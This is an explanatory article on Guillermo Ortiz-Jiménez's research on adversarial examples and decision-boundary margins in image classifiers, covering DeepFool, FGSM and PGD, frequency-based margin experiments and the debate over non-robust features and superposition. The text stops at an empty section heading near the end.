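# Guillermo Ortiz-Jimenez's research on adversarial robustness and what it reveals about deep networks

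## What are adversarial examples, and how can they be used to study a network?

Guillermo Ortiz-Jimenez (also spelt Ortiz-Jiménez) is a machine learning researcher whose doctoral work used adversarial examples to find out what image classifiers learn. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a network that recognises a picture of a panda but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to the human eye.

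Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In one comparison on handwritten digits, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. The digits became barely legible, but 51% were still classified correctly. A deliberately chosen distortion of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size. They also found that a perturbation computed for one network can fool another network trained on different images, so the effect is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

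According to his CV, Ortiz-Jiménez was a doctoral student under Pascal Frossard at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, from November 2018 to October 2023. His profile at ELLIS, the European research network that arranged his visit to Oxford in the first half of 2022, describes his doctoral project as "a geometric look" at generalization and robustness. He joined Google DeepMind in London as a research scientist in January 2024, and his website still lists that post. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, October 2025) lists him as a core contributor to DeepMind's system for putting invisible watermarks into AI-generated images.

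The research on adversarial robustness discussed here consists of three joint works. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) examines how patterns in the training data determine where a network switches from one label to another. Apostolos Modas was equal first author. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a survey published in the Proceedings of the IEEE in 2021, covers what adversarial examples can teach about deep learning when they are not treated only as a security flaw. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) examines why a method of making networks robust that takes little compute can suddenly stop working. Ortiz-Jimenez worked on it during the Oxford visit,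 with Pau de Jorge as equal first author, and it was published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2023.

### Boundaries, margins and the smallest perturbation

A classifier is a function that gives a label to every possible input. An image is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so we can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per number. This space has 150,528 dimensions for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The classifier divides the space into regions, one or more for each label. The decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes, and the margin of an input is its distance to that boundary.

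Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues define the margin through an adversarial perturbation, meaning a small change chosen to make the classifier give a wrong label. Let F be the classifier, x an image and S the set of directions in which changes are allowed. The smallest adversarial perturbation is the shortest δ in S for which

F(x + δ) ≠ F(x),

and the margin of x in S is the length of that δ. If S contains every direction, this is the ordinary distance to the boundary. If S contains only some directions, the margin tells us how far the boundary lies when we may move in those directions alone.

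Two pixels are enough to see how this works. Take a linear classifier with weights w = (3, 4). It computes the score w·x and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The image x = (2, 1) has a score of 3×2 + 4×1 = 10, so it is a cat. For a linear classifier the boundary is a straight line, and the margin is

|w·x| / ‖w‖ = 10 / √(3² + 4²) = 10 / 5 = 2.

The shortest route to the line runs along w itself. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the perturbation as −(w·x / ‖w‖²)w, which here is −(10/25)(3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6). It takes the image to (0.8, −0.6), where the score is exactly zero, and any further push turns the cat into a dog. (The negative pixel is harmless. The 2020 paper also lets perturbed images leave the legal range of pixel values, because it measures distances and has no need of plausible pictures.)

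The margin can grow if the input may move only in certain directions. If only the second pixel may change, the margin grows to 10/4 = 2.5, and if only the first may change, it grows to 10/3, or about 3.3. Moving the input along the direction (4, −3) never changes the score, since 3×4 − 4×3 = 0, so the margin there is infinite and the classifier is called invariant in that direction.

Deep networks have curved boundaries, so no such formula applies to them. DeepFool instead uses a series of linear approximations. It computes the gradient at the current point, takes the step that would reach the boundary if the network were linear, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure is greedy and may miss the shortest perturbation. Any change that flips the label is at least as long as the margin, so any error in DeepFool's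 estimate of the margin is an overestimate.

### The worst change within a budget

Researchers can search for the smallest change that flips the label, or they can fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed, and search for the change within it that most raises the network's loss. The loss, which training is designed to reduce, is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. In most of this work, the budget applies to each pixel separately, so no pixel can change by more than ε.

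Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the quickest approximate answer, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The gradient ∇ₓL measures how quickly the loss L rises as each pixel increases. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

For the cat at (2, 1), the loss rises as the score falls. Both weights are positive, so the attack lowers both pixels. The perturbation is (−ε, −ε), and the new score is 10 − 7ε, where 7 is the sum of the weights' absolute values. With ε = 1, the image moves to (1, 0) and scores 3, so it is still classified as a cat. With ε = 1.5, it moves to (0.5, −0.5) and scores −0.5, so the attack succeeds. The label flips once ε passes 10/7, or about 1.43.

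The shortest perturbation, (−1.2, −1.6), changes the second pixel by 1.6, which exceeds a budget of 1.5 per pixel. Yet its straight-line length is 2, slightly less than the 2.02 of the FGSM change that reaches the boundary. Whether a change counts as small depends on how it is measured, so robustness figures based on different measures are not interchangeable.

The same arithmetic explains why image classifiers are so vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if a linear classifier has n inputs and its weights have an average magnitude of m, the worst change within the budget ε shifts the score by εmn. The effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights have similar magnitudes, the typical random shift is only about εm√n, so with 150,528 inputs the deliberate change is nearly 400 times as effective as the random one. This argument doesn't require a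 deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM with a budget of 0.25, on pixels between 0 and 1, raised the error rate to 99%.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training tries to remove the weakness by perturbing the training images at each step so as to raise the loss, and then training on the perturbed versions. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a problem with two layers:

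min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum represents an attacker looking for the perturbation that most damages the network with its current weights. The trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights for which even that perturbation does little harm.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice an attack stands in for it. FGSM replaces the loss around x by a straight-line approximation, L(x) + δ·∇ₓL, and solves that easier problem exactly. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

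xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

The number α is the step size, and Π stands for moving the image back inside the budget whenever a step has left it.

PGD does no better than FGSM on the two-pixel classifier. With ε = 1.5 and steps of 0.5, it takes three steps to reach the point that FGSM reaches in one, because the gradient points the same way everywhere. The two attacks give different results when the loss has high curvature, meaning that its slope changes quickly as the input moves. Suppose that changing a single pixel by δ raises the loss by δ − δ², with a budget of 1. The slope at the start is +1, so FGSM jumps to δ = 1, where the straight-line approximation predicts a gain of 1 but the real gain is zero. PGD with steps of 0.25 moves to 0.25 and then to 0.5, where the slope is zero and the gain is 0.25, the most that the budget allows.

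Each step of the attack needs a new gradient, so the computation needed for training rises in proportion to the number of steps. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report in the survey that adversarial training can take up to fifty times as much computation as standard training. Training with FGSM is appealing because it uses only one step, but it can fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness within a few training iterations.

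Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly when nobody attacks it, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack. Measuring robust accuracy with a weak attack can overstate how robust the network is. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM in training and cut a digit classifier's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but FGSM is a weak attack, so this result doesn't show how well the network would withstand a stronger one.

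PGD is a much harder test. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five sample images per dataset, and the final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that attacks using only gradients will rarely do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, had a robust accuracy of 46% against their strongest attacks. The true figure could be lower, since an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist.

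### Features, frequencies and inductive bias

One influential explanation for why a network that classifies well can have a boundary so close to its inputs concerns the patterns available in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With the two classes written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful for predicting the label if the average of y·f(x) is positive. Ortiz-Jimenez and his co-authors call such patterns discriminative. A useful feature is robust if it stays useful after the worst perturbation within the budget, and non-robust if a permitted change can erase or reverse its connection with the label.

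In another two-pixel world, the first pixel is 2 for every cat and −2 for every dog, and the second is 0.1 for every cat and −0.1 for every dog. Each pixel predicts the label perfectly. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can lower a cat's first pixel only to 1.5, which still indicates a cat, but can lower its second pixel to −0.4, which indicates a dog. The first pixel is therefore a robust feature and the second a non-robust one. Standard training does not distinguish between them because, as Ilyas and colleagues stress, the ordinary loss rewards a feature only for how well it predicts the label.

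The division is less clear in real images. The survey acknowledges that researchers had often used the terms loosely for whatever separates standard networks from robust ones. Adversarial examples also don't all have to exploit a feature of the data. Some come from blind spots in one particular set of trained weights, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs". Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such cases in 2019.

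In a photograph, nobody knows in advance which directions carry the useful features. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore measured margins along the directions of the discrete cosine transform (DCT). The DCT rewrites an image as a sum of fixed wave patterns, from low-frequency ones, which vary slowly across the picture, to high-frequency ones, which vary from one pixel to the next. There are as many patterns as pixels, so no information is lost. The patterns are also at right angles to one another, so changing the amount of one leaves the amounts of the others unchanged.

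With two pixels there are two patterns, the even one (1, 1) and the alternating one (1, −1). The earlier image (2, 1) is 1.5 times the even pattern plus 0.5 times the alternating one. The classifier with weights (3, 4) has a margin of about 2.0 along the even pattern and 14.1 along the alternating one, so it depends much more on the overall brightness of the image than on the contrast between the pixels. We could have seen this from the weights. We can't do that with a deep network, but we can still measure its margins.

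All three works use the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's decision to find out what the classifier has learned. In the earlier example where both pixels predict the label, one classifier could look only at the first pixel and another only at the second. Both would always be right, so no test set drawn from that world could distinguish them. Which one a training method produces depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to pick one solution among the many that fit the data. The smallest perturbation shows which pixel the classifier uses. For a cat at (2, 0.1), it has length 2 and changes only the first pixel if the classifier uses that pixel, but has length 0.1 and changes only the second if the classifier uses the other. A security engineer would conclude from the same measurement that the second classifier is easy to attack.

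The survey gives some general reasons for reading adversarial examples this way. They are easy to compute, they transfer between networks trained on the same data, and they resemble one another across images. We would not expect any of this if they were random flaws in a network. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call these properties hints. A small margin shows that the output is sensitive in some direction, but not that something in the training data caused this sensitivity. Establishing that requires changing the data, retraining the network and checking whether the boundary moves.

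## Where do networks place their decision boundaries, and what moves them?

*Hold me tight!* claims that an image classification network builds its decision boundary only along directions that help tell the training classes apart. It also claims that small shifts in the training samples can move the boundary a long way. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested both claims by retraining networks on altered data.

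They measured margins by confining DeepFool to one subspace at a time, that is, to all the combinations of a few chosen directions. At each step the algorithm discards the part of the gradient that points outside the subspace. For a linear classifier with weights w, the margin of x in a subspace S is

|w·x| / ‖P_S w‖,

where P_S w is the part of w that lies in S. If w hardly points into S at all, the denominator is close to zero and the margin is enormous. Repeating the measurement in a series of subspaces at right angles to one another gives a profile of how far away the boundary lies in each. PGD would not serve here, because it does not measure a distance.

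### A test with a known answer

The first test used artificial data in which only one direction separated the two classes. Each of the 10,000 training points had 100 coordinates. The first was +5 for one class and −5 for the other, and the other 99 were random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A random rotation then mixed the coordinates so that the label couldn't be determined from any single input. A network with ten hidden layers of 500 neurons each classified new points with 100% accuracy.

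The median margin across 1,000 points was 2.50 along the useful direction and 102.0, about forty times as large, in a random three-dimensional subspace orthogonal to it. The network's decision boundary cut across the useful direction, and the network was nearly invariant along the others.

The margin of 2.5 doesn't fit the paper's definition of the data. If the classes sit at +5 and −5, a boundary halfway between them is 5 away from each. A plain logistic regression on the same data had a similar median margin, 2.49, so the deep network is probably not the cause. A gap of 5 between the classes, instead of 10, would produce both figures, but the paper doesn't explain the mismatch. The comparison between directions holds either way.

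An ideal classifier would have an infinite margin in the useless directions. Even a linear classifier falls short, because random noise never cancels exactly in a finite training set. Suppose we set its weights by adding up all 10,000 training points, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. Each point adds 5 to the weight of the useful coordinate, for a total of 50,000. In a noise coordinate, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, but their sum still has a typical size of √10,000 = 100. The margin along that noise coordinate is therefore about 500 times the margin along the useful one. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of training points.

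Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use this argument to explain both why their network's margins are finite and why they fluctuate, but it explains the fluctuation less well. In the useless three-dimensional subspace, the middle 90% of the logistic regression's margins lay between 185 and 201, while the deep network's lay between 31 and 230. For any linear classifier, the ratio between the margins in two subspaces is the same at every point, so the deep network's wide spread suggests that its boundary is irregular.

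Measured margins also depend on the directions chosen and the size of the subspace. A random three-dimensional subspace that could overlap with the useful direction had a median margin of only 27.9, because it included part of that direction. On real images, margins along random directions were much the same everywhere. Godfrey (2023), in *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example*, restricted attacks on an ImageNet classifier to randomly chosen input coordinates, and attacks on few coordinates rarely succeeded even with a large perturbation budget. Margins are comparable only between subspaces of equal size, which the 2020 paper uses within each dataset.

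### Swapping and removing frequencies

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the margins of networks trained on three real image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They measured margins in groups of neighbouring DCT patterns, running from low to high frequency. On MNIST and ImageNet the margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, while on CIFAR-10 they were fairly even across the spectrum. Different architectures trained on the same dataset had similar margin profiles.

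The pattern on MNIST and ImageNet could arise because the useful information in these images is mostly coarse, or because the design of convolutional networks makes them respond to coarse patterns whatever the data contain. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers "flipped" the datasets by swapping the amounts of each low-frequency pattern and its high-frequency counterpart in every image. The two-pixel image (2, 1), for instance, becomes 0.5 times the even pattern plus 1.5 times the alternating one, or (2, −1). Flipping loses no information, since a second flip restores the original.

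Networks trained on flipped MNIST and ImageNet also had flipped margins, small at high frequencies and large at low frequencies, though the new profiles were not exact mirror images of the originals. On CIFAR-10 the profile was too flat for a flip to show clearly. A fixed sensitivity to coarse patterns cannot explain the flips on MNIST and ImageNet.

The researchers also ran the opposite test on CIFAR-10, removing a feature to see whether the boundary disappeared. They kept only the lowest-frequency quarter of the DCT patterns in each training image. A DenseNet-121 trained on these blurred images became nearly invariant to high-frequency changes. So did a network trained first on ordinary images and then for a few epochs (passes through the training data) on blurred ones.

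The blurring cost little accuracy, but only for networks that had trained on it:

| Network | Ordinary training, ordinary test | Ordinary training, blurred test | Blurred training, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.39% | 61.40% | 85.16% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 46.99% | 85.47% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 27.45% | 89.67% |

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain the asymmetry by where the boundaries lie. A network trained on ordinary images has boundaries at high frequencies, so removing fine detail can move an image across one. Training on blurred images creates no boundaries there, so restoring the detail cannot have that effect. The explanation is reasonable, but the often-quoted 27.45% accuracy on blurred images comes from the worst-performing network. After the same ordinary training, VGG-19 classified more than twice as many blurred images correctly, so the dependence on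 fine detail varies a lot with the architecture.

A similar experiment on MNIST qualifies the first claim by showing that a network can leave useful directions unused. The researchers removed the lowest-frequency quarter of the patterns from the images. A ResNet-18 trained and tested on the filtered images scored 98.71%, against 99.53% for one trained and tested on ordinary digits. The finer patterns therefore contain almost everything needed to recognise a digit, yet the ordinary ResNet-18 scored only 15.73% on the filtered images. So a small margin is evidence that the network uses a direction, but a large one is not evidence that the direction is useless, because the network may have found all it needed in other directions.

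Networks also lose boundaries when the data that support them are removed from training. A DenseNet-121 trained on a mixture of low-frequency and high-frequency versions of CIFAR-10 scored 86.59% on the low-frequency images and 57.29% on the high-frequency ones. After 30 more epochs on the low-frequency images alone, its accuracy on high-frequency images fell to 10.01%, no better than chance. The network had lost the high-frequency boundaries even though they didn't interfere with classifying low-frequency images. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Another 30 epochs on the mixture brought the accuracy back to 59.11%. The recovery doesn't show that any trace of the old boundaries survived, since 30 epochs may be enough to learn them afresh.

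### Small shifts in the training samples

For the second claim, the researchers built artificial data whose classes a network could separate along either of two directions. Along the first, the classes sit at +s and −s, as before, but s is now very small. Along the second, the classes alternate in bands, with one class at −60, −40 and so on up to 40, and the other at −50, −30 and so on up to 50. The remaining 98 directions contain noise. The network can use either a single straight cut across the first direction or a series of cuts between the bands.

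When s was below 0.2, the network used the bands and was almost invariant along the first direction. At about s = 0.5 it switched abruptly to the straight cut. Test accuracy was 100% throughout, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the switch.

The switch is surprising because it makes the margin smaller. Cuts halfway between the bands leave every point 5 away from the boundary, whereas the straight cut at s = 0.5 leaves them at most 0.5 away. The training method evidently did not maximize the margin. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues propose that it tends to put training points of the same class into one connected region, joined by straight paths where possible, and that this becomes easy once s is large enough. They concede that another bias might produce the same sharp transition.

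They then used this sensitivity to explain a puzzling effect of adversarial training. They trained networks with a version of PGD that limits the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations stayed concentrated at low frequencies throughout training, yet the margins grew most at high frequencies. On ImageNet, the high-frequency margin grew about a hundredfold, although in the ordinary network it already exceeded the size of the training perturbations.

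On CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks use the whole spectrum, adversarially trained networks were highly invariant at high frequencies. If adversarial training only pushed the boundary away from wherever the attack struck, the boundary should have moved most at low frequencies. The experiment on artificial data suggests another mechanism, because a small shift along the first direction made the network stop using the second one altogether. Adversarial training may likewise shift images along coarse patterns and so lead the network to stop using fine ones. The adversarially trained networks were also less accurate on clean images. The DenseNet-121, for example, scored 82.90%, about ten points below its ordinary counterpart.

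This is an argument by analogy, which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues present as one possible explanation. The perturbations still contained a very small amount of high-frequency energy. An anonymous reviewer of the paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, asked whether the result would hold if training excluded high-frequency perturbations completely, which would be a cleaner test.

A further experiment on real images showed that changing a few training samples can move the boundary, mostly near those samples. The researchers took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, picked 100 training images at random, and replaced each with its own adversarial example, keeping the correct label. After a little more training, the boundary near those 100 images had moved far away in the direction of the original perturbation. It changed much less near 1,000 unmodified images.

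Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjecture that a small set of "anchor" samples fixes each piece of the boundary. They tested this on points from four concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 3 for one class and 4 and 5 for the other. Training on all four spheres put the boundary at an average radius of 3.47. Training on only the two middle spheres put it at 3.50, so the innermost and outermost points had almost no effect on it. Training on only the innermost and outermost spheres put it at 2.75, and accuracy on the middle spheres fell to 54.8%. The researchers say the conjecture needs more evidence, and they had no efficient way to find the anchors of a real network.

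### How data and architecture share the work

The NeurIPS reviewers disagreed about how much of this was causal. One thought the artificial data was too simple to rule out hidden causes in real images, and asked whether DeepFool's errors might depend on how useful a direction is. After Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues responded, this reviewer's doubts about causation largely eased, but some concern about confounding factors remained.

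The filtering experiments answer much of this objection because the researchers changed the data themselves. If DeepFool always overestimated margins at high frequencies, that error could not have produced the flipped profiles. If its error instead grew as a direction became less useful, it could still exaggerate the contrast between directions. But it could not have caused the fall to 10.01% on high-frequency images, which was measured without margins.

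Flipping shows that architecture isn't the sole cause of the margins, but the same four researchers found that it has a strong influence. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) made 32 by 32 pixel images in which a single wave pattern indicated the class and everything else was noise. They retrained the networks with the wave at different frequencies. Most of the networks classified nearly all the training images correctly at every frequency, but they succeeded on new images only at some. A DenseNet generalised at only a few frequencies and did worse than a plain logistic regression.

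Much of this preference comes from pooling, which shrinks the image by merging neighbouring values. Averaging two neighbouring pixels preserves the even pattern but erases the alternating one. When the researchers removed the pooling layers, the networks performed about equally well at all frequencies.

An architecture's neural anisotropy directions are ranked by how readily the architecture separates data along them. To estimate the ranking without any training, the researchers repeatedly gave a network random weights, computed the gradient of its output with respect to the input, and ranked the directions by how large the gradient tended to be along them. Accuracy on the artificial data fell steadily from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

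The list mattered on CIFAR-10 too. The researchers gave every training image a faint mark that revealed its class, placed along chosen directions from the list, and then tested a ResNet-18 on unmarked images. The network did very badly when the mark was near the top of the list, because it had ignored most of what distinguishes cats from dogs, but did well when the mark was at the bottom. In another test, they reversed the images along the list, much as they had flipped the frequencies. The networks still fitted the training data almost perfectly, but their test accuracy fell significantly, whereas flipping the frequencies had lowered the accuracy of VGG-19, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 by less than two points each. One reason is probably that an architecture's own ranking doesn't strictly run from low frequency to high.

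The two papers are compatible. The data determine which directions can separate the classes, and a network tends not to build a boundary where the training images contain nothing to separate. When several directions can separate the classes, the architecture influences which of them the network uses. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues caution that their results mostly concern data that a single straight cut can separate, and they left transformers to future research. Ortiz Jimenez's doctoral thesis, *The inductive bias of deep learning* (2023), starts with these directions and moves on to more general tasks.

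### Later evidence on frequency

The 2020 margin profiles of real images came only from convolutional networks. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, also tested vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. They removed all frequencies above a cut-off from adversarial images, then raised the cut-off step by step. On ordinary convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, accuracy climbed to about 40% and then fell to zero as the finer patterns returned, so the attacks worked mainly through middle and high frequencies. This fits the boundaries Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had found at high frequencies on this dataset. On vision transformers, the attacks already caused errors at low and middle frequencies. Both kinds of network were tested on the same dataset, so architecture probably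 accounts for some of the difference.

Chen and colleagues found that low and middle frequencies mattered more in adversarially trained convolutional networks than in ordinary ones. We would expect this if adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail, since an attack then has to work through coarser patterns. Experiments in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) support this explanation. Ordinary networks classified both the coarse and the fine components of clean images with high probability, but adversarially trained networks gave notably lower probabilities for the fine ones. The paper treats this as a defect, because fine patterns also contain useful information, and proposes an extra module to recover it.

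The contrast between datasets has held up as well. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), an ordinary vision transformer trained on ImageNet relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, though it still relied more on middle frequencies than an adversarially trained one. *The Data-Driven Transferable Adversarial Space* goes further and names the data distribution as the underlying cause of adversarial examples, on the grounds that adversarial directions learned from one network carry over to others. The difference between convolutional networks and transformers suggests that the data are not the whole cause.​

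## Is adversarial robustness useful for more than security?

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* argues that adversarial robustness is useful for more than security. Security researchers had mostly treated adversarial examples as vulnerabilities to fix, and had long been developing new attacks and new defences in response to each other. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues contend that these examples reflect how a network makes decisions. If they are right, studying adversarial examples should help us understand networks, and making networks robust should improve their performance even on tasks that involve no attacker.

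Their evidence includes the margin experiments and universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a network on most of the images we add it to. According to the survey, universal perturbations work because the shortest perturbations for different images point in similar directions and together span only a small part of the input space. These directions are also similar across networks, which is why adversarial examples transfer between them.

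An earlier experiment described in the survey suggests that these shared directions also matter for ordinary classification. When the researchers kept only the part of each test image that lay along these directions, the network's accuracy barely changed. So the directions that an attacker would exploit also carry most of the information that the network uses.

### Learning from wrong labels

The best-known evidence comes from Ilyas and colleagues. They chose a wrong class for each training image, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and relabeled the image with it. To a person, the images look normal but have the wrong labels. The researchers then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unmodified images with correct labels.

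With wrong classes chosen at random, the new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. A second experiment used a fixed rule that sends every image of one class to the same wrong class. If the rule turns cats into "deer", the training images labelled "deer" look like cats and contain only a faint pattern that the first network associates with deer. A network that learned the visible shapes would label ordinary cats as deer and have a test accuracy close to zero, but the new network scored 43.7%.

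Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contain non-robust features that help to classify new images. They also trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images. The first network's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from these images, as we would expect if adversarial examples transfer because networks learn the same brittle patterns.

### Features, bugs or shortcuts?

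The survey's claim that the new network can only have succeeded by using non-robust features is too strong for the random-label images. Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that a perturbation can also nudge a robust feature towards the new label. He trained a linear classifier on these images using only ten robust features, and it scored 23.5% on the normal test set. The same method scored 6.81% on the fixed-rule images, which is below chance, because the robust features there point to the wrong class. The 43.7% accuracy from the fixed-rule images is therefore better evidence that the network used non-robust features than the higher 63.3% from the random-label images.

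Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing worth learning. His attack pushes an image towards the wrong class for one network while keeping it correctly classified by ten others. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment on CIFAR-10 with both standard PGD and his own attack:

| Attack used | Fools the original network | Fools a newly trained network | Retrained network gives the true label | Retrained network gives the shifted label |
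|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| New attack, limit per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, limit on total length | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| New attack, limit on total length | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack fools its target almost as well, but its perturbations don't transfer to other networks, and a new network learns almost nothing about the true classes from them.

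In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that their claim had been that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. They said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples are features, or that the dataset alone causes them. They also noted that the perturbations that don't transfer between models are the same ones that models learn nothing useful from when trained on them, which supports their account of transfer. I find no conflict between this reply and Nakkiran's main result.

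Engstrom and colleagues also replied that networks trained on the fixed-rule images follow the faint pattern more than the visible shape, but the evidence for this is weaker. In Nakkiran's replication, it was true when the attack limited the total length of the perturbation (33.2% against 27.3%), but not when it limited the change to each pixel (23.7% against 40.4%).

Another objection is that a pattern can predict labels without being informative more broadly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built two datasets, one with mainly robust features and one with mainly non-robust features. They trained networks on each, with labels and with three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. They then fitted a simple classifier on top and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The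 lowest ratio across the methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts specific to one way of training.

This dispute is partly about what "real" means. Ilyas and colleagues defined a useful feature by its correlation with the label, and a method that never uses labels gains little from learning a faint pattern that is mainly useful for predicting them. The survey's thesis depends only on the narrower claim that supervised networks use such patterns. But the result limits what we can learn from adversarial examples, which may reflect the training method as much as the images.

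### The superposition explanation

More recent work suggests that adversarial vulnerability may come from how networks store features. A layer with 20 neurons can represent 100 features if it assigns them directions that are not all at right angles, which is called superposition. Because these directions overlap, activating one feature slightly activates others, an effect called interference. Suppose 400 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. Raising each of them by only 0.025 raises the reading for "cat" by 400 × 0.025 × 0.1 = 1. An attacker can alter an image to activate this many features in the right combination, which rarely happens with ordinary images.

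Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, and possibly the main one. Increasing superposition made small artificial networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition in them. The evidence from a real network, a ResNet-18, is less direct because Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition there and had to estimate it from how well a second network could separate the activations into features. The separation worked better for robust networks, which suggests that they have less superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that a formula for an adversarial attack does not establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

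Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism by forcing networks to represent many classes in a narrow layer. On an artificial task, all 1,000 attacks failed when the layer had one dimension per class. With narrower layers, attacks succeeded and closely matched the perturbations the theory predicted. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated, but 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange their features similarly.

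Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10. With a two-dimensional layer, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, one per class, the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, raised it to 0.79 without a narrow layer. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but they have not shown that it is necessary.

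On the superposition account, whether a feature is robust depends on how a network stores it, so the same pattern can be robust in one network and brittle in another. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment works because the perturbations encode interfering combinations of useful features. Adversarial examples would still reflect how a network decides, as the survey argues, but they would carry information about how it stores features as well as about its training data.

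### More readable gradients

The survey's first practical claim is that robust networks are easier to interpret. The simplest way to see which pixels matter to a decision is to plot the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. For an ordinary network the plot looks like noise, while for an adversarially trained one it tends to follow the outlines of objects. Large perturbations also look different on the two kinds of network. When a large perturbation pushes an image towards "dog" on a robust network, recognisable parts of a dog start to appear. Researchers have used a single robust network, trained only to classify, to generate images and fill in missing regions.

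Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues acknowledge that this claim rests mostly on looking at pictures. They knew of no formal study with human subjects that had tested it on robust networks. They also warn that a network can become too robust. It may ignore a change that makes a person see a different object, because the change is small by the chosen measure.

Stevinson and colleagues still describe meaningful gradients as a property of adversarially trained networks. Gorton and Lewis suggest this may be because features should be easier to separate in a network with less superposition. Their measurements support this, but they did not test whether people understand or predict a robust network's decisions any better.

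### Better transfer to new tasks

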